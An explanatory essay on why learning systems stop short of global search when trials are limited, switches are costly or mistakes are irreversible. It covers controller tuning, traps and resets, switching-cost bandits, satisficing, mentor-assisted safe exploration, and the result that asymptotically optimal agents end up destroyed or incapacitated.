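# Why learners stop short of global search when updates are costly or irreversible, and the conservative methods they use instead

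## What makes a learning step hard to undo?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score better next time. Much of the field developed using games and simulators, where a failed attempt uses a little computing time and has no lasting effect. With a robot or a chemical plant, the system gets few attempts, and some of them cause damage, which is sometimes permanent.

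Researchers in several fields study how far a learner should move when it cannot take the move back. Control engineers tune machines with as few experiments as they can. Reinforcement-learning researchers limit how much a system's behaviour may change at each step, or keep a robot within reach of a state known to be safe. Others let the system ask a person before it takes a risk. "Bounded learning" is a convenient label for this work, not an established field. It covers learners with a limit on their trials, their computation or the change they may make.

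### Tuning one machine

A small example from control engineering introduces most of the terms used here. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) tune a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller reads the machine's state (where the cart is, how far the pole leans, and how fast each is moving) and weights each of the four readings by a number called a gain to set the push on the cart. Three of the gains are fixed, and the fourth can take any value from −10 to −2. In each 30-second trial, the cart has to follow three jumps in its target position. The trial is scored by a single number, the cost, which rises with the machine's deviation from its target and with the effort of the pushes.

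The machine together with its tuning program is a *learner*, meaning any system that changes its behaviour based on data. Researchers also call it an *agent* when it acts. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and here the four gains fully determine that rule. An *action* is one push on the cart. An *update* is a change to the learner itself, such as a new value for the fourth gain. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, also distinguishes actions, which affect the state of the environment, from the updates a learning algorithm makes to the policy's parameters, usually on a slower time scale. *Reward* is the score that the learner tries to raise. Control engineers usually use costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped.

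After a few trials, the tuning program can run the gain that has done best so far or try one whose result it cannot yet predict. Trying the uncertain one is *exploration*, which can lose reward. *Regret* is the total reward lost over time compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If the best gain has a penalty of 2 per trial and the first three trials have penalties of 7, 4 and 2, the regret so far is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. Murphy also describes "simple regret", which counts only the last trial and is zero here. An engineer at a test bench may care only about the final gain, so simple regret is enough. If the cart is already at work carrying glassware, total regret is the better measure because the result of every trial matters.

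*Global search* looks for the best option in the whole space, not just the best one near the start. Its crudest form is exhaustive search, which tries every option. In steps of 0.1, the range from −10 to −2 holds 81 settings for one gain, and testing each for 30 seconds takes about 40 minutes. With 81 settings for each of the four gains, there are 81⁴, or about 43 million, combinations, and testing them all would take about 41 years. More efficient global methods need far fewer trials, but they still have to test settings far from any they have tried.

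Gradient descent starts from one setting, estimates the slope of the cost there, takes a step downhill and repeats. It remains usable for neural networks with millions of parameters because it doesn't try to cover the whole space. On hardware, however, estimating the slope typically takes several runs of the real system at very similar settings, as Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. The descent ends at a *local optimum*, a setting from which every small step makes things worse. The *global optimum*, the best setting in the whole range, may be separated from it by bad settings.

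Stopping at a local optimum, usually considered a defect, can be an advantage on a physical machine. In pole balancing, for example, the search may have to pass through controller gains at which the pole falls over to reach a better optimum. Stenger and colleagues note that local methods can avoid unstable settings by staying close to one that already works, but that the result depends heavily on where the search began.

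### Bandits and Markov decision processes

A bad trial can matter later if it changes the options the learner has. The simplest model of repeated choice, the *bandit* problem, assumes that trials don't change the options. Named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", it has the learner pick one of several options, receive a reward, and pick again. The learner gains information from each pick, but a terrible choice reduces only that round's reward.

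A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, drops that assumption. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An action now earns a reward and also affects which state the learner enters next, and so which rewards it can reach.

Within one 30-second trial, the cart and pole form an MDP, since a push now changes how far the pole leans a moment later and so which pushes can still keep it from falling. Between trials, the problem looks like a bandit whose options are the controller's gains. Stenger and colleagues present this as one of the main advantages of tuning a ready-made controller, because the controller handles the dynamics and the learner only has to find the best fixed gains.

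The simplification holds only if someone stands the pole back up before each trial and the previous trial didn't damage the machine. If a gain is unstable, the operator may have to stop the run early to protect the hardware. If the operator is too slow and an axle bends, the next trial measures what is effectively a different machine. The tuning problem is then also an MDP, whose state includes whether the axle is bent.

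### Ergodicity, traps and resets

Most exploration methods that come with a guarantee assume that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They identify this assumption as *ergodicity*, meaning that for any two states, some policy eventually leads from the first to the second with probability 1. They object that researchers present it as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. For example, a model helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a careful skier avoids going down into a valley that has no lift.

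Textbooks often define ergodicity more strictly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical definition under which every fixed policy must end up circulating within the same set of states, wherever it starts. A robot that can stand still in either of two rooms doesn't meet this definition, because the policy "stay put" keeps it in whichever room it started. It does meet Moldovan and Abbeel's looser definition, because it can always walk back. The looser definition is the relevant one for judging whether mistakes are permanent.

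Where ergodicity fails, there may be *traps*. A trap is a set of states that the learner cannot leave once it has entered. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning from demonstrations, defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to another trap state. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. The two definitions can disagree, since a room with no exit and excellent rewards is a trap only under the first. Kosoy's definition shows why traps are worse than ordinary mistakes, which add to regret for a while and then stop. Once the learner is in a trap, its regret keeps growing, and nothing it learns afterwards can bring its average loss per step down to zero.

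A learner can also fall into a trap by taking a small risk many times. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. On a single trip, the direct route earns more on average, about 89 points against 80. But the robot's chance of surviving 100 trips on that route is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. Over 23 or more trips, the detour also has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips.

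A *reset* removes the problem by returning the environment to a starting state. An episodic simulator does this automatically at the end of every attempt, or *episode*. Each episode stops at a terminal state, such as a crash, but learning continues because every terminal state leads to a fresh start, whatever the agent does there. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) treats the learning process as an endless loop of episodes. It proves that if episodes have a finite average length, the loop has a unique steady state under any policy, meaning a fixed long-run pattern of visits to its states. Any state the agent could reach in the first episode is therefore open to it again in a later one. Resets make every mistake recoverable, so a simulated helicopter that crashes can take off again in the next episode.

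In robotics, resetting the environment outside a simulator takes a hard-coded routine or a person who puts things back by hand, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017). Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical training setups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes. A person could reasonably step in only every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours or days. When Sharma and colleagues made resets that rare in simulated tasks, standard methods struggled and often got stuck, as did methods designed to work without resets.

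A robot also cannot recover from some states by itself. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach, and a person has to fetch it. Resetting the crashed helicopter means paying to repair or replace it.

Theory has mostly studied settings where, as in a simulator, mistakes can be undone. Kosoy observes that most methods with performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of nearly all learning theory in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They count resets and ergodicity-like conditions as forms of one assumption, that good performance later can always make up for an error now.

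Some analyses compare the learner with a reference policy only on the states the learner visits, which can hide the harm of an irreversible mistake. Once the learner falls into a trap where every action is equally bad, it shows no further regret, because the reference policy could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and the reference policy from the same state and let each act separately, so that the harm of falling into the trap counts as regret. Their reference is a *mentor*, a supervisor whom the learner can ask what to do and who need not be optimal.

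### Three costs that last

Traps are only one reason a learning step may be hard to undo. Trials, actions and updates each have lasting effects, and these effects need different remedies.

A trial yields information, but it uses up part of a budget, and the time it takes cannot be recovered. In controller tuning, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that one run on the physical plant may take minutes and stress the hardware. Stenger and colleagues contrast the millions of interactions that deep reinforcement learning typically needs with the tens of experiments that may suffice for a controller with a handful of gains. Switching between settings can also be slow. If one parameter is the temperature of an industrial process, the operators have to wait for the plant to heat or cool before the next run.

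A learning step is hard to undo when no later action can reverse its effects. A robot that closes a door can open it again to practise. Plaut and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The damage can extend beyond the learner, and unlimited trials would not repair it.

The change an update makes to the learner itself is often the easiest of its effects to reverse. An artificial learner's parameters are numbers in a file, and engineers routinely save copies, called checkpoints, so they can load an old one if training goes wrong. This works only if somebody kept a copy from before the damage and notices the damage. Loading the copy also discards anything useful the learner has picked up since. Most importantly, a checkpoint restores only the learner. One oversized step can do lasting harm because, until someone discovers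 the bad update, the altered policy chooses actions and collects the data for further updates.

A learning step can use up time, change the learner, or change the outside world, and these effects can occur separately. A simulator run uses computing time without affecting the outside world. Training a language model on a fixed collection of text changes the model without any action in the world. On the cart and pole, all three can happen at once. Suppose the tuning program jumps from a gain that works to one that makes the pole swing out of control. An engineer can restore the old gain within seconds but can't recover the 30 seconds of machine time. If the pole hit the track hard enough to crack a sensor, the old gain now runs on a machine it wasn't tuned for.

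## Why does a learner with limited trials stop before finding the best answer?

Even if no trial ever cracks a sensor and the engineer can restore any old setting without penalty, a learner with a limited number of trials usually has to stop before it can be sure it has found the best combination of settings. With ten settings to tune, being sure can take billions of trials.

### Counting the trials

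A trial reveals the score at one setting. To infer anything about other settings, the learner must assume something about how their scores are related. Benning (2025) points out in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that without any assumption, the learner would have to try every possible setting. The usual assumption is a *Lipschitz condition*, a limit L on how fast the score can change between nearby settings. If L is 1, moving a setting by 0.05 changes the score by at most 0.05.

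In *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, Nesterov (2012) calculates how many trials a learner then needs to guarantee finding a combination of settings that scores within ε of the best. There are d settings, each ranging from 0 to 1, so the possible combinations fill a d-dimensional cube. The distance between two combinations is the largest difference in any one setting.

Nesterov's proof uses an imaginary opponent who answers every test with a score of 0 and decides only at the end what the function was. Suppose there is one setting to adjust, with L = 1 and ε = 0.05, and its range is divided into ten cells of width 0.1. After nine tests, at least one cell is still untested. The opponent can place a peak there that rises from 0 at the edges of the cell to 0.05 at its centre. This peak satisfies the Lipschitz limit and is consistent with every answer, yet the best setting the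 learner has tested scores 0.05 below it. Ten tests are enough, because placing one at the centre of each cell puts every setting within 0.05 of a tested one.

In general, the cells are 2ε/L wide, so the cube has L/2ε cells along each side and (L/2ε)ᵈ in total. The example needs 100 trials with two settings and 10¹⁰ with ten, which would take 317 years at one trial per second. Doubling the precision multiplies the count by 2ᵈ, or 1,024 with ten settings. Even the four gains of the cart-and-pole controller, rescaled to this cube, would need 10,000 runs of 30 seconds, or about three and a half days of machine time.

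Nesterov shows that no method beats an evenly spaced grid in the worst case, because every test may return zero and leave the learner with no hint of where to look next. Choosing points at random helps little, because if the peak is equally likely to be in any cell, the learner still has to test about half of them on average. Measuring slopes as well as scores also helps little, since Benning notes that in the worst case the slope is zero at every tested point too.

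### What gradient descent guarantees instead

Gradient descent avoids exponential growth in the number of trials because it does not guarantee finding the best answer. Nesterov shows that if the gradient (the slope in every direction) changes no faster than some rate M, a step of the right size lowers the function being minimized by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2M.

Let D be the difference between the starting cost and the lowest possible cost. The steps together cannot lower the cost by more than D, so in any run of N steps, at least one begins at a point where the squared gradient is no larger than 2MD/N. If M and D are both 1, then 800 steps are enough to find a gradient of length 0.05 or less. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, although M and D may grow with the size of the problem. On a physical machine, each gradient takes roughly one more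 trial than there are settings, so with ten settings the 800 steps take about 8,800 trials, compared with ten billion for the grid.

In return, the learner is guaranteed a point where the landscape is nearly flat. The global optimum is such a point, but so is every local optimum, plateau and saddle point, where the landscape rises in some directions and falls in others. The opponent's landscape is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent meets its guarantee before taking a step and never comes near the peak.

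Classical theory often assumes that the gradient is large wherever the score is far from the best, so that any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. Benning objects that this is unrealistic for machine learning, where saddle points vastly outnumber local minima. A learner on a physical machine may have to settle for an even worse answer if it can only move through settings it has certified as safe.

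### Trading knowledge for search

Few real problems look like the opponent's function, which is flat everywhere except in one cell out of ten billion. Benning argues that a function drawn at random is unlikely to behave that way. Bayesian optimisation, the method behind much controller tuning, builds on this idea. It starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and narrows it with each trial, so it can manage with tens of experiments. Benning also proves that, for a broad class of random functions, the progress of gradient methods becomes almost perfectly predictable as the number of dimensions grows, though that progress can still end well short of the global optimum.

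A learner that knows how the score is structured can need far fewer trials. Suppose the score is a sum of ten separate curves, one for each setting. The learner can then vary one setting at a time while holding the others fixed, and 91 trials give the same guarantee as ten billion did before. The learner has to know that the score has this form, because the guarantee fails if two settings interact.

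Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, quantifies how structure affects the difficulty of a different kind of search, where the goal is to find a short program that generates a given sequence of numbers. The searcher proposes candidate programs and sees only a score for each, such as the number of terms it gets right. Each candidate has several open fields, such as which operation to apply at each step. The difficulty depends on what Silva calls the *coupling width*, the largest number of fields that have to change together to affect the score.

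Silva gives an exact formula for one family of programs. With 20 fields of two choices each, the best possible search needs 11 candidates on average if the score responds to one field at a time. It needs 63 if the fields only count in groups of five, and about 524,000 if all 20 have to be right together.

Building knowledge into the search can shorten it, but Silva proves that each bit of knowledge can at most halve the number of candidates left. If the shortest program is 40 bits long, a search without built-in knowledge may have to score about 2⁴⁰ candidates, roughly a trillion. Thirty bits of knowledge could at best reduce that to about a thousand.

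The rate of one bit for one bit holds only when a single program fits and the score gives no partial credit for coming close. Knowing that a function is the sum of ten curves helps much more, since that one fact replaces billions of trials. This doesn't contradict Silva, because each setting in the sum changes the score by itself, so the coupling is as weak as it can be. A learner should expect the one-for-one rate when nothing improves until everything is right.

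Silva's own system avoids some of this work by inferring part of a program's structure directly from the data, without using the score. However, it can find only programs of the forms it can build. Overall, it recovered a program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences.

Faster computing doesn't loosen these limits, because a learner facing an unknown function lacks information that it can get only by running trials. Nesterov's count and Silva's count of scored candidates both hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. A program that solves the logic problem 3SAT is given the whole problem and only needs to compute, so a better algorithm can speed it up. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the new algorithm takes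 time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n).

### Paying for each change of course

So far we have assumed that every trial costs the same, whatever came before it. But when a plant has to heat up or a factory has to rebuild a production line, most of the cost comes from switching between options.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a bandit problem in which each switch between options adds 1 to the learner's loss. The learner has T rounds and k options, and it sees only the loss of the option it picks, a number between 0 and 1. An opponent fixes these losses in advance and may choose any pattern. The learner's regret is its total loss, including the switching penalties, minus the total loss of the best single option over the whole period.

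For a fixed number of options, the charge raises the growth of the best achievable regret over T rounds from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. At a million rounds, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10,000.

A simple method reaches the higher figure. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of length B and sticks to one option within each block. It makes only T/B decisions, so it switches at most T/B times. Each decision involves up to B times as much loss, so the ordinary regret becomes B × √(T/B), which equals √(TB). Longer blocks reduce the number of switches but increase the ordinary regret, and the two are equal when B is the cube root of T. For a million rounds, that means blocks of 100, with at most 10,000 switches and a further regret of about 10,000.

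Dekel and colleagues' main result is that no method can do substantially better against the worst pattern of losses. In their construction, all the options share a fluctuating background loss, and one option is always better than the rest by a small gap g. A learner that stays with one option can't tell whether a low loss comes from a good option or a dip in the background. Switching lets the learner compare two options against nearly the same background, but noise blurs each comparison, so it takes about 1/g² switches to identify the best option with confidence.

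The learner can therefore either keep comparing and incur about 1/g² in charges, or stop comparing and lose up to g in every round, which adds up to gT. The worst gap g for the learner makes these two amounts equal, which happens at T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, that gap is 0.01, and the learner loses about 10,000 either way.

If each change carries a charge of 1 and there are a million rounds, the learner can stop once the remaining differences are much smaller than 0.01 per round, because they aren't worth resolving. Without the charge, each of the 1/g² comparisons needed to resolve a difference of g loses only about g, so the total loss is about 1/g. Setting that equal to gT gives a threshold of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold with the charge.

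The background has to be designed carefully, because if its fluctuations were independent from round to round, the learner could run each option for a long stretch, average the results and find the best with only k − 1 switches. An engineer tuning a steady machine with ordinary measurement noise has this easier problem. The T^(2/3) rate is a concern for a plant whose conditions drift, where a morning result for one setting can't be compared with an afternoon result for another. The difficulty also depends on the learner seeing only one option at a time. If the learner could observe what every option would have lost, regret would grow as T^(1/2) even with the charge for switching, because the learner could gather information without switching.

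*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the exact rate. For a fixed number of options it is T^(2/3) divided by (log T)^(2/3), so the simple block method is slightly worse than optimal. Gan's method makes up to four switches at random moments within each block and gives most weight to the losses observed just before and just after a switch, where the comparison is cleanest. At a million rounds the logarithmic factor is between five and six, and unknown constants multiply both rates. The comparison of 10,000 with 1,000 therefore shows how the two problems scale but doesn't predict results for any particular system.

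### When a rational learner stops learning

The bandit learner keeps switching because its regret counts every round equally. A learner that gives more weight to near-term rewards may stop experimenting altogether, even if it reasons perfectly.

Suppose a seller has no production costs. At price x, average demand is 1 − x, so the best price is 0.5 and earns 0.25 per period. The seller doesn't know this and believes that demand is 1.2 − 1.5x. If that were true, the best price would be 0.4, with predicted sales of 0.6. Average sales at 0.4 are also 0.6, so the seller earns 0.24 per period and sees no evidence that the belief is wrong.

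Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study whether sellers end up in such positions. Their seller knows that demand is a straight line with random noise around it, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and values what it will learn from trying a different price. They prove that if the seller discounts the future at all, its belief about the slope of demand ends up wrong with probability one, except in a few cases, such as when the best price exactly equals cost. The companion paper, *Part I* (2026), proves the same result for decision rules that respond smoothly to beliefs.

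The seller stops short because the price varies less over time. Sales reveal the slope only when the price differs from its past average. As the seller grows more confident, another experiment becomes less valuable, so the price changes less. Smaller price changes reveal less about the slope, so the seller's belief also changes less, and the price settles before there is enough evidence. In simulations with a true slope of −1, the median estimate after 1,000 periods was −1.57 from one starting belief and −0.66 from another. This seller faces no traps. Where traps exist, they give a Bayesian agent another reason to stop exploring.

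So far price changes have been free. Kaji and colleagues prove that when each change carries a fixed charge, the seller changes its price only finitely many times, and that its belief about the slope again ends up wrong with probability one. The seller changes its price only when it expects to gain at least as much as the charge. Over time, its beliefs settle, and so do its estimates of what each price is worth. Once those estimates have almost stopped moving, each further change must raise the estimated value of the seller's current price by at least half the charge. That value has an upper limit, so the changes eventually stop. The price is then constant, and the seller can learn nothing more about the slope. The result also holds for sellers who look only one period ahead.

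Their theorem is about the seller's belief, and a seller with a wrong belief may still have stopped at the best price, for instance if that is the highest price allowed. In the example above, the seller has stopped at the wrong price, since moving from 0.4 to 0.5 would gain 0.01 per period. If each period counts for 90% of the one before, these gains are worth 0.1 in total. If the charge for changing the price is above 0.1, the seller would be right to stay at 0.4 even if it knew the true demand. With a smaller charge, the move would be profitable, but a seller who is confident that 0.4 is best has no reason to make it.

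Kaji and colleagues show that an infinitely patient learner can avoid stopping early. It can keep experimenting until it knows the true demand, and the loss from experimenting vanishes from its long-run average. They note that the usual goal in bandit research, regret that grows more slowly than time, assumes the same infinite patience, so a method can meet that goal and still be a poor choice for anyone with a finite horizon. Their model is narrow, however. It has one action and a straight-line response, and the seller learns only from its own sales. Outside data, or a rule that forced the seller to vary its price, could change the conclusion.

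Learning needn't stop if data arrive regardless of what the learner does. In an example from Nguyen's *Prescribed Bayesian Efficiency under Lifetime Adjustment Costs* (2026), a learner publishes an estimate of a coin's bias while someone else keeps tossing the coin. The published estimate starts at 1/2, and after one head the best estimate is 2/3. Leaving the published estimate at 1/2 adds 1/36 to the expected squared error of the next prediction, while updating it incurs the charge for a move of 1/6. Nguyen asks whether the learner can keep its estimate close to the best current one forever while its total charges stay finite.

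Whether a learner can stay close enough to its best current estimate with finite total charges depends on the charge for very small moves. Let c(x) be the charge for a move of size x. Even a learner that always publishes its best current estimate accumulates error in proportion to log T, because it doesn't know the true bias. Nguyen requires the extra error from lagging behind that estimate to be negligible compared with log T. This is possible with finite total charges exactly when the integral of c(x)/x from 0 to 1 is finite. The integral is finite if the charge is proportional to the distance moved, since c(x)/x is then constant, but infinite if every move has the same fixed charge, since c(x)/x is then proportional to 1/x.

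In the coin example, a learner who publishes every revision under a proportional charge faces an infinite total charge, because the nth move has a size of about 1/n and those sizes add up without limit. Waiting helps because upward and downward moves cancel before the learner is charged for them. One schedule that works divides time into stretches, each twice as long as the last, and updates at most j² times in the jth. The extra error in that stretch is then proportional to 1/j², and the distance moved is proportional to j/2^(j/2). Both series have finite sums. If each update carries a fixed charge instead, the total is finite only if the learner makes finitely many updates. The published figure then stays wrong forever, while the learner's private estimate keeps improving.

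Very few updates can be enough. Nguyen proves that a learner needs on the order of (log T)^(3/2) updates to hold the extra error over T tosses to the order of √log T. For a million tosses, that is about 50 updates, ignoring constant factors. The bandit learner needed thousands of switches over the same period because it had to switch to learn.

### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a stopping rule in which the decision maker sets an *aspiration level*, a score that would be good enough, then examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. This rule, which Simon called *satisficing*, does not depend on knowing which option is best.

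Satisficing changes how many trials a learner needs. If one option in a hundred is good enough, a learner drawing at random needs 100 trials on average to find one, whether it has two settings to tune or two hundred. The chance of finding none in 300 trials is about 5%. This is consistent with Nesterov's bound. In the opponent's ten-dimensional landscape, the cell with the peak makes up one part in ten billion of the cube, so a learner that will accept only the peak still needs billions of trials. Satisficing takes few trials only when good options are common, and the learner may not know in advance whether they are.

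Satisficing can be explained as ordinary optimisation that accounts for the resources search uses. The learner stops when one more trial would use resources worth more than its expected gain. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, in which an agent generates several variants of itself in each generation and keeps the best, and each variant uses resources. More variants always speed up the agent's improvement. On the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On harder problems, the gain approaches a finite ceiling, so the best number of variants is smaller. Extra search can also be harmful if the agent's evaluation measures the wrong thing, because more variants then bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

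Reinhard Selten, an economist who worked on bounded rationality, objected to this way of thinking because a decision maker can't find the best moment to stop without knowing how good the untested options are likely to be and what resources further search will use. In an unfamiliar problem it knows neither. Working out the optimal amount of search is then harder than the original problem, and the decision maker would also have to decide how long to spend on that calculation. Similarly, an agent needs to know how hard its problem is before it can use Lo and Zhao's formula.

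In Selten's alternative, aspiration adaptation theory, the learner adjusts its aspirations during the search. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to software agents with several goals. Each goal has its own aspiration level on a scale of a few steps. If some option meets every current level with room to spare, the agent raises the level for its most urgent goal by one step. If no option meets them all, it lowers the level for one designated goal by a step and looks again. An engineer tuning the cart could do the same, first demanding a tighter limit on the cart's position error and then, if no gain achieves it, accepting a little more motor effort. The engineer never has to say how much effort one centimetre of accuracy is worth, or estimate what the untested gains might achieve.

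Satisficing does not guarantee how close the final choice is to the best. It also tells the learner when to stop but not how to choose the next trial. A satisficing learner that picks options at random may need only a hundred trials, but any one of those trials could use a controller gain that throws the pole into the track.

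## Why is trying everything dangerous when some mistakes are permanent?

If each untried action has a 1% chance of ruining the learner, the learner has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 trials, the same as the delivery robot that kept crossing a crowd. To have a 95% chance of surviving all 500, it would have to keep the risk of each trial to about one in 10,000. The robot's risk was known, but a searching learner doesn't know which untried actions are dangerous, and without outside information it can only find out by trying them.

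A learner can survive an endless series of trials only if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first trial has a risk of 1/4, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving them all is one half. If the risk is the same on every trial, the chance of surviving them all is zero, however small that risk is.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why a learner needs some further assumption. The learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which before trying one.

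Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. If the learner takes the first action, its regret after T steps is zero in the world where that action leads to Heaven and T in the world where it leads to Hell. The second action reverses the two. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds, and no rule has lower expected regret in its worse world. No learner can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the same example, taken from earlier work by Marcus Hutter, to show that reinforcement learning in unrestricted environments is not learnable in this sense.

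Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third action lets the learner wait and collect 0.5 per step. A learner that waits forever never enters Hell, but it earns 0.5 less per step than it would in Heaven, so its regret is again T/2. To reach Heaven, it has to try an unknown action that might lead to Hell instead.

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups. Most research assumes, through resets or ergodicity, that the learner can recover from every error. The learner can then try both actions, spend a short time in Hell, and settle on the better one. They also include in this group measures of regret that ignore the harm of having entered a trap.

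A smaller body of work allows for permanent errors but gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid them. In some studies, the learner knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. In others, it starts with a policy known to be safe, and someone resets it from time to time. The guarantee depends on that prior knowledge being correct.

The least common assumption is that the agent has help from a mentor who is available and knows enough to avoid Hell. Plaut and colleagues make this assumption, and present it as a complement to the other two for settings where resets and reversible errors are unrealistic. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) likewise conclude in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own. Some researchers instead study learners that have no mentor but may decline to act, as in *Learning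 When Not to Learn* (2025).

### Why a learner in a trap can count as optimal

Because learners can't guarantee low regret in general environments, theorists have also studied a weaker goal called *asymptotic optimality*, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. A policy's *value* is the reward the learner can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position.

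The strong version requires the gap between the two values to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. A weakly optimal learner may therefore keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends on them shrinks to zero.

Both versions measure the gap from the learner's current situation. Once the learner has entered Hell, every action gives a reward of 0, so even the best policy from there gets 0 and the gap is zero. The learner therefore counts as asymptotically optimal from its second step onwards, even though its regret grows by 1 at every step.

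Leike notes that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. He nevertheless concludes that it is the only non-trivial criterion for general environments that is achievable and doesn't depend on the agent's initial beliefs. Researchers still design methods to meet it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that their agent gets within any chosen margin of the best value in the long run, provided its set of hypotheses includes a correct description of its own future rewards. The agent predicts the return from each action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction, but it picks one at random at a fixed rate.

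Random exploration of this kind is dangerous near a trap. Suppose a robot has ten actions and picks one at random 1% of the time. In one state that it often visits, one of the ten would destroy it. Even if the robot correctly predicts that this action is terrible, it has a 0.1% chance of taking it on each visit, so its chance of surviving 5,000 visits is about 0.7%. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

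### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Exploring more carefully doesn't remove the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that any asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, however it explores. Their agent has to do well in every *computable* environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired precision. Such a world never resets, and it may have traps or change over time.

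In the theorem for strongly optimal agents, "everything" means every plan a program could specify, carried out for any finite number of steps, from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. The agent must carry out each one infinitely often, with probability 1.

Suppose a robot works near a cliff, and driving along the edge at full speed counts as a single action. The robot does this 20 times, finds no benefit and never does it again, although it often has the chance. Now suppose a second world is identical except that a 21st run brings the maximum reward forever. Nothing the robot has seen distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the 21st run. In the second world, the gap between the value it achieves and the best possible value therefore never closes. That world is computable, so an asymptotically optimal robot has to do well there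 too, which means it must make the 21st run. The same reasoning applies to the 22nd run and every later one.

The argument depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the *No Heaven Assumption*, which says that the agent's value never approaches the maximum in the true environment. If the robot could already count on near-maximal reward forever, the imagined world would offer nothing better, so the robot could stop exploring. Under this assumption, the agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely many times, as long as it cannot expect to receive it almost all the time.

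Trying everything leads to destruction because small risks compound with repetition. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible* if, in some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a fixed plan would bring it about with at least some fixed positive probability ε. The robot must run along the cliff infinitely many times, and each run carries at least an ε risk of a fall, so its chance of never falling is zero.

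The theorem therefore means that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but it covers only opportunities that recur in a lasting share of the agent's time.

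Being incapacitated in this sense is not always bad. A chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent acting in the physical world would have to lose much of its ordinary capacity before it had no way to destroy itself. But a robot that had permanently sealed off every cliff would also fit the definition if it had no other way to destroy itself. They acknowledge that an event may become inaccessible for reasons largely unrelated to real incapacity. The theorem also gives neither the odds of the two outcomes nor the time until one occurs, so an agent could run for a very long time before either happens.

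Cohen and colleagues simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on, while other squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. Three agents designed for asymptotic optimality explored until they fell into traps, early enough that they earned less than the researchers' own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor that knows where the traps are. The agents used approximate planning and the traps were unusually dense, so the experiment illustrates how exploration can cause permanent harm but doesn't indicate how often such failures would occur elsewhere.

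### The Bayesian agent that stops exploring

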